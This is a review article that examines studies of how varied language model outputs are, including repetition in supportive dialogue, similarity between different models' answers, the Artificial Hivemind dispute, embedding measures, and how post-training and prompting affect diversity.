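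The researchers suggest that the template helps explain the high ratings. But they compared models with people, not replies that follow the template with replies that don't, so the models' fluency or steady politeness could also explain them.

*HEART* (2026) also found that models varied their tactics less than people did but received higher ratings. People and models each wrote the next supportive message in 300 conversations, and a language model labeled the messages with 15 counseling strategies, such as reflective statements and reframing negative thoughts. People used the strategies more evenly, with a gap of 60 percentage points between their most and least used strategies, compared with 71 to 80 points for the four model families. Human judges preferred the model's message in 46.8 percent of comparisons and the human one in 35.8 percent, with the rest tied.

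The instructions told the models to acknowledge feelings, which favors certain strategies and may have caused some of the narrowness. Running the models at a temperature of zero may also have contributed, although changing the temperature had little effect on plots in the studies of stories. In 20 conversations where the person seeking help was angry or resistant, human writers more often named the tension or set a boundary, while models tended to repeat reassurance and problem-solving. The leading models lost their advantage over the average human writer in these conversations, but the sample was small.

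### Repetition from turn to turn

A person who keeps talking to the same model has more chance to notice its habits. *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue* (Zhan, Gueorguieva et al., 2026) found that a tactic in one supportive turn reappeared in the next with probability 0.50 to 0.56 for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, and 0.27 for human supporters. BERTScore, a standard measure of similarity in meaning, was about 0.86 for both models and humans, so it did not detect the difference.

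Chance accounts for part of the gap, since a turn with more tactics is more likely to repeat one from the turn before. The human turns averaged 21 words and used two of the ten tactics. If all tactics were equally common and each turn were independent of the last, a tactic used in one turn would reappear in the next 20 percent of the time. The small Qwen models in the same study used about 4.5 tactics per turn, which would raise that rate to 45 percent.

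Still, Zhan and colleagues found that models were much more likely to use a tactic when their previous turn had contained it, while for people the previous turn made little difference. Users also tended to be less willing to come back when there was more repetition. The correlation is modest (−0.29), and troubled conversations might produce both the repetition and the reluctance to return.

More varied wording does not solve the problem. Zhan and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen model that started with a repetition rate of 0.57. Training that rewarded good replies and encouraged less predictable tokens left the rate unchanged. Adding a reward for changing tactics instead reduced it to 0.42, and simply listing the earlier tactics in the prompt reduced it to 0.40. Humans wrote the earlier supportive turns in all these tests, so it is unclear whether the model would keep varying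 its tactics in a conversation where it wrote all the supportive turns itself.

### Rich vocabulary in model-written dialogues

Models can also write both sides of a dialogue, often to produce training data. These dialogues can have a more varied vocabulary than human ones. In *ConvoGen* (Gody, Goudy and Tawfik, 2025), GPT-4o invented characters, a situation and an opening line, and agents then played the characters in conversation. The researchers measured variety as the average number of consecutive words it takes for repetition to push the share of different words below 72 percent. Three collections of casual human conversation scored between 50 and 63, and the synthetic sets scored between 80 and 129.

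This score is computed within each dialogue and then averaged, so it does not measure whether the dialogues resemble one another. A thousand copies of one dialogue would score as well as the original. Gody and colleagues mention that models tend to produce "highly similar templatic conversations" when they receive the same examples. To counter this, they kept replacing the example in the prompt with newly generated ones, which raised the average score from 80 to 84 in their most controlled comparison. That gain is in vocabulary, and the dialogues may be just as templated as before.

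*Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (Wang, Keedy and colleagues, 2026) offers partly contrary evidence. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 play 240 people seeking support from GPT-5.4, and compared the results with transcripts of real counseling. They describe the synthetic conversations as comparable in structure to the real ones, and their main evidence is that the simulated patients revealed about as many of 21 personal attributes, 9.03 on average against 9.11. But the study did not compare sequences of moves, and the number of attributes revealed doesn't show the order in which they came up. The mix of attributes also differed, with the severity of a patient's depression coming up in 86 percent of the synthetic conversations and 27 percent of the real ones.

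The simulated patients had a more varied vocabulary than real patients but much flatter emotions. Wang and colleagues scored the emotional tone of each patient turn with a word list and measured how much it changed over the conversation. If a real conversation were paired at random with a synthetic one, the real one would vary more in arousal, the calm-to-excited dimension, about 96 percent of the time. Some of this difference may come from length, because the synthetic turns were longer and averages over more words fluctuate less. *REALTALK* (2025), which compared real 21-day chats with model-written ones, also found that people varied more in emotion, and it found the models excessively empathic.

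A direct test of structure would label the function of each turn and compare the resulting sequences. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) describes such a method for simulated users. It reduces each turn to its dialogue acts, such as informing or requesting, and discards details like names and prices. It then compares how often each sequence of acts occurs in human and model dialogues, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

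JSD(P, Q) = ½ × [sum of P log₂(P/M)] + ½ × [sum of Q log₂(Q/M)]

P and Q are the shares of each sequence in the human and model dialogues, and M is their average. The result is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the two sets have no sequences in common.

Suppose half of human customers state their need and then ask a question, and half do the reverse, while a model playing a customer always states the need first. Both acts are equally common in both sets, so comparing single acts gives a divergence of 0 and misses the difference in order. Comparing ordered pairs of acts gives a divergence of 0.31, because the two orders have shares of 0.5 and 0.5 among the humans and 1 and 0 for the model.

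### Two models left to talk

When two models talk to each other without a task, they often end up repeating themselves. *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* (2025) reports on 50 conversations that started from different seed sentences and ran for 25 turns each. In 35 of them, the models fell into a loop, each repeating the other's last message. The conversations also drifted far from their original subjects.

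In a better-known case, two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 talked to each other. More than 90 percent of these conversations moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to exchanges of symbols, according to the summary in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026). Anthropic called this pattern a "spiritual bliss" attractor, after the mathematical term for a state toward which a system tends from many starting points.

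Ko and Geiping tested whether other models have their own attractors. They ran 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics, pairing models with copies of themselves and with other models. They converted each message into an embedding and subtracted the average for its topic to reduce the topic's influence. On a map of these embeddings, the self-paired conversations started close together and then moved apart, and each model ended in its own region. The same happened when the models had neutral roles instead of opposing sides, and repeated runs of selected debates ended in similar places.

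The models also differed in how they conversed. Claude Haiku often commented on the conversation itself, Grok seldom agreed with its partner, and Nemotron agreed most of the time. So these conversations tend to end in similar ways for a given model but in different ways across models.

The numerical evidence for separate regions is weaker than the maps suggest. For each model, Ko and Geiping divided the average squared distance between its endings and those of the nearest other model by the spread of its own endings. They treat any value above 1 as a sign of separation, and every model scored above 1. But as with the story triplets, the average squared distance between two groups is the sum of both groups' spreads and the squared distance between their centers. The ratio is therefore above 1 unless the other group has no spread and the same center. Two models with identical distributions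 of endings would score 2, and four of the eight models scored less than that.

When different models debated each other, their endings were on average 23.6 percent closer together than when each talked to itself. The figure ranged from 68.0 percent for GPT-4o mini paired with GPT-4.1 nano to slightly below zero for Grok paired with Gemini Flash. Claude Haiku moved least toward its partners and drew them toward its habit of commenting on the conversation. Some of this convergence is expected because two speakers in one debate respond to the same remarks, while the self-paired endings come from separate debates. Two people would probably also end up closer after a shared debate, but the study included no human pairs for comparison.

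## Do different models give the same answers?

Unlike models in a conversation, models that answer the same prompt separately can't influence each other, so any similarity between their answers must come from the prompt, training or chance. The best-known study of this similarity is *Artificial Hivemind* by Jiang and colleagues. In September 2026, Schaeffer and colleagues disputed its main example and its baseline. In November, Qiu and colleagues replaced the study's single measure of similarity with 25 measures.

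### The original claim

Jiang and colleagues collected 26,070 open-ended requests, meaning ones with many good answers, from real users. They took short English requests from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and had GPT-4o pick out the open-ended ones. About 58 percent ask for creative content, such as a poem about a sunset, and others ask for ideas, advice or opinions. Three people checked a sample of 100 requests, and the majority judged 89 of them open-ended.

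More than 70 models answered 100 of these queries, 50 times each. The similarity figures given earlier, such as 0.71 to 0.82 between models, come from 25 of those models.

Rewording the prompt made little difference. The researchers had GPT-4.1 reword 30 of the queries in four ways each. A model's answers had an average similarity of 0.82 when the wording was the same and 0.78 when it differed. Queries that allow more answers did not produce much more variety either. The average similarity was 0.80 for queries that at least one rater thought had more than 20 reasonable answers, and 0.84 for the others.

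To test whether models overlap, Jiang and colleagues pooled the 1,250 answers that 25 models gave to each query, selected the 50 most alike and counted the models that had written them. If every model gave its own distinct answer, all 50 would come from one model. On average, they came from about eight. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that 50 answers drawn at random would come from about 22 models, so the result is closer to what distinct models would produce. But the count depends on wording as well as ideas, so a model that repeats itself almost word for word can fill the top 50 alone, even if the other 24 express the same idea in their own phrases.

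The example that made the paper famous is a request for a metaphor about time. The paper's original version reported that the answers of 25 models "form just two primary clusters", one describing time as a river and the other as a weaver.

### One river and a long tail

Schaeffer and colleagues gave nearly the same request to 15 models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, most of them newer, and collected 50 answers from each. Claude Fable 5 then read the 750 answers and identified the metaphors for time in each. A river appeared in 80.5 percent of them, a sculptor in 18.4 percent, a pickpocket in 16.4 percent and a weaver in 13.6 percent. Another 33 metaphors were rarer. The shares add up to more than 100 percent because some answers contain several metaphors.

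They also labeled 2,150 answers, written by 43 models, that Jiang and colleagues had shared with them. The river appeared in 90.2 percent of those, a thief in 4.5 percent and weaving in 3.3 percent. Weaving, the metaphor in the second cluster, was only the third most common in the original data.

If anything, this correction makes the models look more alike. If answers split evenly between two metaphors, two random answers would use the same one half the time. When the river appears in 80.5 percent of answers, both answers in a random pair mention it about 65 percent of the time. At 90.2 percent, both mention it about 81 percent of the time. Schaeffer and colleagues object to how the concentration is described, and they say explicitly that they do not dispute the concentration itself.

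The long tail of metaphors also depends on answers that list alternative metaphors. These make up 132 of the 750 answers, and most come from five of the models. Among the 617 answers that give a single metaphor, the river's share rises to 85.1 percent, and the effective number of metaphors is 1.9, compared with 6.2 for the full set. Of the 37 metaphors, 26 never appear in a single-metaphor answer.

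Schaeffer and colleagues think the tail matters because it shows that the models can produce alternatives, which a different prompt might bring out. They report that rewording the request raises measured diversity.

Time is also an unusually favorable example. The researchers chose eleven other topics in advance, such as love, silence and food, and time had the most uniform answers within each model. Across all twelve topics, the most common idea accounted for 48 percent of the answers that Claude could classify, and about a fifth of the answers did not fit any idea. The effective number of ideas was 3.3, so 15 models from three companies still had about as much variety between them as three or four equally common ideas.

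Jiang and colleagues have not replied directly to the critique, but in a revised version of their paper, dated October 6, 2026, they call the weaver cluster "secondary." They do not cite the critique, and they still say in the abstract that different models produce strikingly similar outputs.

### How similar are two different ideas?

The baseline used by Jiang and colleagues is easy to exceed because it consists of pairs of answers to different prompts, which can have little in common. One answer might introduce an invented religion while the other explains what would happen if the air contained more oxygen. The median similarity of such pairs is only about 0.11.

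Schaeffer and colleagues therefore looked at pairs of answers to the same prompt that use different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor. To find these pairs for 15 prompts, they had Claude Fable 5 assign each answer to one core idea. For 50 prompts, they used software to cluster the answers by their embeddings and took pairs from different clusters. For comparison, they used figures from Jiang and colleagues, which are in the last row of the table.

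| Pairs of answers | Median similarity | Above 0.7 | Above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different prompts | 0.11 | – | 0.05% |
| Same prompt, different ideas according to Claude | 0.70 | 54% | 20% |
| Same prompt, different clusters | 0.72 | 61% | 32% |
| Same prompt, all pairs | – | 81% | 61.2% |

Thus, even answers with different ideas often score above 0.8. But pairs from the original study exceed 0.8 about two to three times as often, so an effect remains under the stricter baseline.

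This residual effect is weaker evidence of similarity between models than it seems. The original figures come from a run at a temperature of 2, and *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) describes them as covering pairs from the same model. The different-idea pairs, however, came from a pool of 43 models. The ratio may therefore reflect repetition within each model more than similarity between models.

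A gap would also appear among people, because the original pairs include answers that share an idea and the different-idea pairs exclude them. If a few people in a group chose the river, their answers would raise the group's similarity above the different-idea baseline. The residual effect shows that some answers repeat an idea, but not that models repeat ideas more than people do.

The stricter baseline could be too strict because it consists of model answers. Any style that models share when they write about the same topic is therefore counted in the baseline instead of the effect.

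Poets and philosophers have compared time to a river since antiquity, so people might choose that metaphor as often as models do. Only human answers to the same prompts can show whether they do. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot on three prompts with paid online participants, but did not use the results because they suspected that most of the submissions were AI-written.

### A comparison with human answers

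Davey and colleagues found human answers in OpenAssistant, a collection of chat messages written by volunteers. They chose 390 prompts, 30 in each of 13 languages, with about three human answers per prompt. Then 23 open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, answered each prompt 50 times. Using the same embedding model as Jiang and colleagues, they found these average similarities:

| Two answers to the same prompt by | Average similarity |
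|---|---|
| The same model | 0.857 |
| Different models | 0.750 |
| Different people | 0.657 |

Asking several models instead of asking one model repeatedly closes about half of the gap in variety between one model's answers and those of several people. In 245 of the 253 possible pairs of models, the two models' answers were more alike than different people's answers were. All eight exceptions involved one of two very small models that often wrote incoherent text in languages other than English.

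The pattern held in every language except Basque, where people's answers resembled each other more than different models' answers did. Models tend to handle Basque poorly, and errors can make answers differ without adding new ideas. In general, the better a model translated into a language, the more its own answers in that language resembled one another compared with people's. This remained true when the researchers excluded cases where a model often answered in the wrong language. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that sameness will not disappear as models improve.

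The main weakness of the comparison is that the models' answers were much longer, averaging 2,337 characters against 585 for the people's. Long answers to the same question tend to overlap, while short ones may each address a different part of it. When Davey and colleagues cut every answer to 500 characters, the difference between one model and several people hardly changed. It also persisted when they used two other embedding models and a measure of shared letter sequences. But they did not repeat these checks for different models, so the gap between 0.750 and 0.657 is less certain.

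The study, which covers general chat requests, is the best available evidence that different models' answers are more alike than different people's. D K and Hatzel's story triplets suggest the same about plots.

### What embedding similarity misses

All the similarity scores so far come from embeddings. To find out what these scores measure, Qiu and colleagues had eight people rate 90 pairs of model answers on a five-point scale, with three ratings per pair. The raters first judged overall similarity and later judged meaning and form separately.

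Embedding similarity had a correlation of 0.417 with the ratings of meaning and 0.140 with the ratings of form, though the second could be chance. One pair of answers had an embedding similarity of 0.852, but the raters gave it 3 out of 5 for meaning and 1 out of 5 for form. Matching the answers sentence by sentence with the same embedding model raised the correlation with meaning to 0.606. Ratings of form correlated most strongly with whether both answers used lists (0.590) and how long they were (0.412).

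The researchers edited some of the pairs to vary their form while keeping their content. This may have made embeddings look worse at detecting form than they are on ordinary answers. The weak result for meaning matters more, because claims about shared ideas depend on embeddings detecting meaning.

Qiu and colleagues then compared 18 models on 279 open-ended prompts from the original collection, after removing any instructions about style or format. Each model contributed at least 30 answers per prompt. Their 25 measures cover meaning, vocabulary, grammar, layout and style. To put these on one scale, they used the score N described earlier:

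N = (D_random − D_inter) / (D_random − D_intra)

The table gives a selection of the results.

| Measure | Same model (D_intra) | Different models (D_inter) | Random pairs (D_random) | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding of the whole answer | 0.101 | 0.176 | 0.895 | 0.905 |
| Sentence-by-sentence matching | 0.263 | 0.321 | 0.559 | 0.805 |
| Use of lists | 0.072 | 0.161 | 0.368 | 0.700 |
| Length in characters | 486 | 1,511 | 2,296 | 0.433 |
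| Shared phrases (BLEU) | 0.837 | 0.939 | 0.992 | 0.341 |
| Use of headings | 0.080 | 0.404 | 0.507 | 0.242 |
| Type of opening | 0.068 | 0.324 | 0.357 | 0.115 |
| Type of closing | 0.100 | 0.304 | 0.327 | 0.101 |

N compares two influences on an answer, the question and the model. The numerator is how much closer two models' answers become when both models answer the same question. The denominator is that amount plus the further gain in closeness when both answers also come from the same model. N is therefore the question's share of the combined effect, not a direct measure of how much models agree.

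For embeddings, the question accounts for 0.719 of the reduction in distance and the model for 0.075, so N is 0.719 / 0.794, or 0.905. For openings, the question accounts for 0.033 and the model for 0.256. The topic of an answer therefore depends mainly on the question, while its opening depends mainly on the model. This would be true even if different models' answers contained very different ideas. Qiu and colleagues treat N as a relative ranking and report the raw distances beside it.

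The raw distances are more informative about sameness. Answers from different models are only 22 percent farther apart than two answers from one model when compared by sentence matching, but five times as far apart when compared by use of headings. These figures support Qiu and colleagues' conclusion that models "say similar things in different words".

Their study does not test whether models share plots or arguments. The measures they call "structural" are length, paragraph density, headings and lists, which all describe layout. Two essays with identical headings and lists can argue opposite cases, and two stories of very different lengths can have the same plot. Sentence matching comes closest to measuring content, but it leaves names and settings in place and does not extract a sequence of events or reasons.

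### Are models becoming more alike?

*Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) compared 68 models from 12 providers, released between March 2023 and July 2026. Each model answered each of the 100 queries from *Artificial Hivemind* once. It also suggested unusual uses for ten everyday objects, a creativity test called the Alternate Uses Task. The researchers measured the embedding distance between models that different providers released at around the same time.

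On the creativity test, the average distance fell from about 0.50 among the earliest models to below 0.40 among the latest. On the open-ended queries, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. To check that the trend did not depend on particular models, Patel and colleagues repeated the analysis 1,000 times with different models representing each provider, and the distance fell every time.

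Qiu and colleagues examined a shorter period with more measures. They took one model per year from 2024 to 2026 from each of five families: Gemma, Qwen, OLMo, GLM and Granite. Within models, 22 of the 25 measures changed by more than chance would explain, and on 17 of those, distances fell, meaning that each model's answers became more alike. Between models, 21 measures changed, and distances rose on 14.

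The two studies agree where they overlap. The embedding distance between different models also fell in the data of Qiu and colleagues, by 10.0 percent. The distance between models in their use of lists fell by 39.8 percent, but it rose by 78 percent for vocabulary richness, 85 percent for openings and 169 percent for closings.

Counting 14 rising measures out of 21 weights them all equally, so how an answer ends counts as much as what it means. Several measures also overlap, such as whether an answer has lists and how many list items it has. The most important result for shared ideas is the 9.6 percent rise in distance by sentence matching, because this method agreed best with people's judgments of meaning. Part of that rise may come from length, since different models' answers diverged in length by 31.5 percent and a long answer contains sentences with no counterpart in a short one.

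The trend also depends on few models. Five models a year give only ten pairs to compare, and the researchers' uncertainty estimates account for the choice of prompts but not the choice of models. All 15 models were open-weight, and their sizes and designs changed from year to year. The evidence is fairly good that each family's models became more repetitive, but weaker that models in general are growing apart.

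Post-training may help explain why meaning and style move in different directions. Qiu and colleagues compared two models, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, after successive stages of post-training. The embedding distance between the two was 0.252 after fine-tuning on examples. It fell to 0.172 after preference optimization and to 0.164 after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The two models also became more alike on measures of sentence matching and shared phrases.

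Distinctive habits, such as particular openings and closings, mostly appeared during fine-tuning on examples. The later training stages increased the differences in openings, closings and headings but reduced the difference in how densely the models used lists. Both models come from the Allen Institute for AI, so similar training methods could explain some of the convergence in meaning. Comparing two models from rival companies would be a better test.

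### Disagreements about facts and about definitions

Some of these disputes have a factual answer. Labels on the original data are enough to reject the two-cluster description of the time metaphors. Nobody has collected the data needed to show how often people would compare time to a river, or whether different models would still be more alike than different people if everyone wrote at the same length.

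Other disputes are about what counts as the same answer. Suppose one model compares time to a river in a single sentence, and another makes the same comparison in three paragraphs under a heading. The second answer adds little for someone consulting several models to get more ideas, but the differences in length, layout and phrasing are clues for someone trying to work out which model wrote a text. Jiang and colleagues are mainly concerned with getting more ideas, while most of the 25 measures used by Qiu and colleagues are more relevant to identifying the model.

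The choice of baseline also depends partly on definitions. Pairs of texts with different ideas help readers interpret a similarity score. Comparing models' answers with human answers shows how much variety would be lost if models replaced people, so a study that claims models threaten human variety needs the human baseline, whichever measure it uses.

In an article by the University of Washington's Allen School (2026), Yulia Tsvetkov, who co-authored *Artificial Hivemind*, warns that convergence could lead to "shared blind spots and correlated errors" in fields such as medicine. This widely reported claim may be true, but the study did not test it. *Artificial Hivemind* deliberately used queries without a single right answer, so ten models that all compare time to a river have made no error. Testing for shared errors requires questions that models can get wrong and a count of how often they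 give the same wrong answer.

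## Causes: theory, training data and attempts to restore variety

Companies train their models with similar methods and partly similar data, and either could explain why models repeat themselves and resemble one another. According to one prominent theory, the problem comes from the people who rate models' answers during post-training.

### A preference for familiar text

People tend to prefer text that is familiar and easy to process. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias and argue that it causes preference training to reduce the variety of a model's outputs. In a common form of that training, people choose the better of two answers, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. Developers then train the language model to earn high rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from its original probabilities.

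The theory gives an answer y the reward

r(y) = u(y) + α log p(y)

Here u(y) is how useful the answer really is, and p(y) is its probability under the original model, which stands in for familiarity. The strength of the bias is α. Training looks for the new distribution q that maximizes the average reward minus β × KL(q‖p). KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far q has moved from p, and β is the weight of the penalty. The solution is a standard result:

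q(y) ∝ p(y) × exp(r(y)/β) = p(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(u(y)/β)

If several answers are equally useful, the last factor is the same for all of them, so only the power 1 + α/β changes their relative probabilities. Any bias toward familiar text makes this power greater than one, so common answers become more common and rare ones rarer.

Suppose a model has four equally good plots for a prompt, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. If α equals β, each probability is raised to the power of 2. Dividing the results (0.16, 0.09, 0.04 and 0.01) by their sum gives new probabilities of 0.53, 0.30, 0.13 and 0.03, and the effective number of plots falls from 3.6 to 2.9. If α is four times β, the power is 5, the probability of the most likely plot rises to 0.79, and the effective number falls to 1.8.

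The algebra is correct for whole texts, but the example applies it to plots, which works only if every plot leaves the same freedom of wording. A plot loses more of its share under squaring when its probability is spread over many wordings. In the earlier invented example, token A had a probability of 0.9 and led to 1,024 endings, while B had a probability of 0.1 and led to one. Squaring the probabilities of the finished texts gives B about 93 percent. Sharpening can therefore favor a rare plot that the model always tells in the same words over a common plot that it tells in many ways.

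Zhang, Yu and colleagues tested whether the bias exists using 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct. The more probable answer in a pair tended to be rated more helpful. An answer one standard deviation more typical had 42 to 47 percent higher odds of getting the higher rating, depending on which base model supplied the probabilities. Some of this apparent bias may be good judgment, however, because equally correct answers can differ in quality, and clear writing is both more predictable and more helpful.

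The test also provides little evidence about the size of the power. It estimated α at 0.57 with one base model, using the average log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole text. For a 300-token answer, 0.57 per unit of the average equals 0.0019 per unit of the total. If β were 0.1, the power would be about 1.02, compared with 6.7 if 0.57 were used directly. A power of 1.02 can still change the wording, because long texts differ enormously in total probability. But it would barely affect the choice between two plots, turning a fourfold difference in probability into a 4.1-fold one. Raters may also react directly to a familiar plot, which this test did not examine.

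### Where in training variety falls

The theory covers only preference training. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, found that much of the loss of diversity can come earlier. They studied the seven-billion-parameter OLMo 3, whose developers released a copy of the model from every training stage.

One version, Think, reasons before it answers and learned from about 2.3 million examples written by two other models. Another version, Instruct, started from the fine-tuned Think model and learned from another 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources. Both then went through preference optimization and reinforcement learning. A third group of models had reinforcement learning only. The researchers collected 16 outputs per prompt on 15 tasks and measured the average embedding distance between the outputs. The table shows the changes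 in diversity as a percentage of the base model's.

| Version | Fine-tuning on examples | Preference optimization | Reinforcement learning | Diversity retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| Reinforcement learning only | – | – | −7 | 93 |

Think lost most of its variety before its own preference training began, so raters' tastes could have contributed to that loss only indirectly, by shaping the two models that wrote its training examples. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the loss to the small number of sources, noting that Instruct regained a median of 40 percent of the lost diversity when it was trained on examples from more sources. But the two sets of examples also differed in other ways, such as whether they included reasoning. A cleaner test would change only the number of models that wrote the examples.

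For story prompts, Think's average embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20 and its Vendi Score fell from 6.9 to about 2.6, while its score for variety of phrasing rose from 0.23 to 0.80. The stories used more varied language to express more similar content. A language model judge preferred them to the base model's stories more than 97 percent of the time. The models trained with reinforcement learning alone kept nearly all of the base model's variety on these prompts, but their stories won only about half of the comparisons.

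Some of the base model's variety was probably worthless. D K and Hatzel excluded the same base model from their triplet study because its stories were incoherent. For tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues separated the variety lost by removing wrong answers from the variety lost among right ones. The loss among right answers made up 83 percent of the total on an instruction-following test and less than 10 percent on one programming test. Stories have no right answers, so this method cannot be used to measure how much of their lost variety was worth keeping.

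Karouzos and colleagues also made Think answer without reasoning first. This did not restore variety on most tasks, although the embedding distance between stories rose by 0.046. They conclude that methods applied after training cannot solve the problem on their own, but suppressing the reasoning is only one such method.

### Elias in the lighthouse

Hamilton and Mimno tried to trace 11 words that recur in model-written stories to the training data. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and a small OLMo model five versions of the request "Write a story", 1,000 times each. More than half of the 20,000 stories included a lighthouse, and 48.1 percent included a keeper. Elias appeared in 26.5 percent, Mara in 16.7 percent and Elara in 13.1 percent. The other six words were occupations such as clockmaker, librarian and baker. Claude titled 56 percent of its stories "The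 Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

These words are much rarer in human fiction. "Elias" occurred 2,428 times per million words in the models' stories and 2.7 times per million in a collection of contemporary novels. The rates were similarly low in amateur stories on Reddit and in the web pages in OLMo 3's initial training data. The researchers then searched OLMo 3's post-training data and identified 78,958 stories.

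| Stage | Stories | Stories with any of the 11 words | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on examples | 68,674 | 2,092 | 3.0% |
| Preference optimization | 6,876 | 548 | 8.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 3,408 | 370 | 10.9% |
| All stages | 78,958 | 3,010 | 3.8% |

The share rises from stage to stage, but even in the last stage it is far below the 88.3 percent in the models' stories. Copying the training data in proportion would not produce such a large increase.

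Sharpening could make lighthouse stories dominate a model's output if they were the largest single kind in a very mixed collection. Suppose they made up 3 percent of a model's stories after fine-tuning, and the other 97 percent were divided evenly among 970 kinds. Squaring the probabilities would raise the lighthouse share to 48 percent, and cubing them would raise it to 97 percent. But this calculation treats all stories containing the 11 words as one kind. In OLMo's data, those stories cover many subjects, including fan fiction and toilet humor.

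The form of the request may matter more. Many stories in the data are about particular characters from games, cartoons and other media, so the model may have learned to write these stories only when a user asks for something specific. Lighthouse stories could make up much more than 3.8 percent of the training stories written for requests that give no details. Hamilton and Mimno did not report that share.

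They suggest that training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, leaving generic stories as the safe choice, but they did not test this. Preference optimization uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and they counted only the preferred ones. If the rejected stories mention lighthouses just as often, the training would not favor lighthouses. Alternatively, an older model may already have had these tendencies and passed them on through the examples it wrote, which would leave their origin unexplained. The trace covers only OLMo because the search depended on its public training data.

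Stories that share a character name or setting do not necessarily share a plot. Elias the lighthouse keeper could find a letter, murder a smuggler or fall in love. Hamilton and Mimno found a severe lack of variety in content, but they did not compare the events of the stories.

Models may still be able to produce the options they rarely use. Matthews and Hamilton (2026), in *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, generated 1.1 million poems with 16 models. Every model used the word "light" in more than 40 percent of its poems. The most common 1 percent of rhyming pairs accounted for 31 to 50 percent of each model's rhymes, compared with 12 percent in a much smaller collection of published poems. Yet each model produced between about 9,800 and 20,100 different rhyming pairs. If models can also produce plots they rarely use, a change in prompting or sampling might make those plots appear more often.

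### Temperature and prompts that ask for something different

In their triplet study, D K and Hatzel varied temperature from 0.2 to 1 and top-p from 0.85 to 1 at three training stages of a small OLMo model. In the version with only fine-tuning, raising the temperature reduced the share of comparisons in which the model's other story was the closer match from 99.2 to 76.9 percent. Temperature had little effect after preference optimization, and top-p had no consistent effect at any stage.

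They also tried negative prompting, in which the models in each group took turns writing, and each was shown all the group's earlier stories and told to be as different as possible. A model's own stories became less alike, but they usually remained more similar to each other than to other models' stories. Models' stories also stayed much closer to one another than to human ones. Similarity was judged by a small trained model that had agreed with people in 77 percent of cases, so it could have missed some changes in plot.

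Schaeffer and colleagues had more success with rewording. They tested five variants of their request for a metaphor on 15 models and 12 topics. In one, they told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. In another, they asked it to predict what most models would write and then do something else. The poet prompt had the largest effect, raising effective rank (roughly the number of independent directions in which the embeddings vary) from 17.4 to 28.9 within models and from 43.7 to 120.2 for all models together. Length doesn't explain this increase, because the poet prompt produced the shortest answers.

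The number of ideas changed much less. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48 to about 35 percent. The effective number of ideas rose from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance. The share of answers that did not fit any of the ideas also roughly doubled, to between 39 and 45 percent, which makes both figures harder to interpret. The experiment did not test whether the answers were still good.

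These results need not conflict with those of D K and Hatzel. A one-sentence metaphor is easier to vary than a plot, and embeddings also respond to wording. The comparisons also differed, since Schaeffer and colleagues measured whether answers became more varied than before, while D K and Hatzel used triplets to compare models with people.

A model's stories could become twice as varied without changing the result of a triplet. In the earlier notation, let the human spread σ² be 1, the model's spread τ² be 0.3, and the squared distance between their centers d² be 0.2. The expected squared distance is then 0.6 between two of the model's stories, 2 between two human stories, and 1.5 between a human story and a model's. Doubling τ² to 0.6 changes the distances to 1.2, 2 and 1.8. The model's story is still closer to the reference on average than a person's, whether a person or the model wrote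 the reference. D K and Hatzel's results therefore show that negative prompting did not make models as varied as people, but they do not rule out a smaller improvement.

### Output formats that narrow the choice

Asking for answers in certain data formats can reduce their variety. In *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models*, Tapan Parikh gave 44 models 31 requests for a single word, such as "Name a tree", and varied only the format of the reply. The main measure was surprisal, which is higher when a model gives an answer that other models seldom give. Surprisal fell from 1.80 bits in ordinary chat to 1.58 in JSON, and XML had a similar effect. YAML and CSV had no significant effect, and putting the word in square brackets raised surprisal by 0.13 bits.

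When asked to pick a word, the models answered "serendipity" 41 percent of the time in chat and 64 percent of the time in JSON, and the number of different words fell from 52 in chat to 36 in JSON. The most common answer was the same in both formats in 28 of the 31 categories, so JSON mostly strengthened existing preferences. Using software to force the models to produce valid JSON had almost no further effect. Parikh suspects that the main cause is training models to use software tools, because this teaches them to answer in JSON and XML.

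One-word answers have no plot, but the effect still matters in practice to anyone who collects stories or survey answers through software, because the data format might narrow the results. Testing the effect on plots would require requesting the same stories in prose and in JSON.

### Asking for several answers at once

*Verbalized Sampling* also proposes a remedy of the same name, in which the user asks for several responses, such as five stories, together with their probabilities. The reasoning is that a model asked for one joke will most likely give a stock joke, but will most likely give a varied list if asked for five. Asking for probabilities as well is supposed to recover the base model's distribution. The proof shows only that an answer in this form could reproduce that distribution if the stated probabilities were accurate, and only experiments can show whether real models do so.

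The table shows the results for stories. Embedding diversity is the average embedding distance multiplied by 100. A language model judged quality, and people rated how different the plots of two stories were, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Request | Embedding diversity | Quality | Plot difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One story | 22.2 | 59.3 | 2.74 |
| Five stories | 29.6 | 56.9 | 2.76 |
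| Five stories with probabilities | 34.7 | 56.5 | 3.06 |

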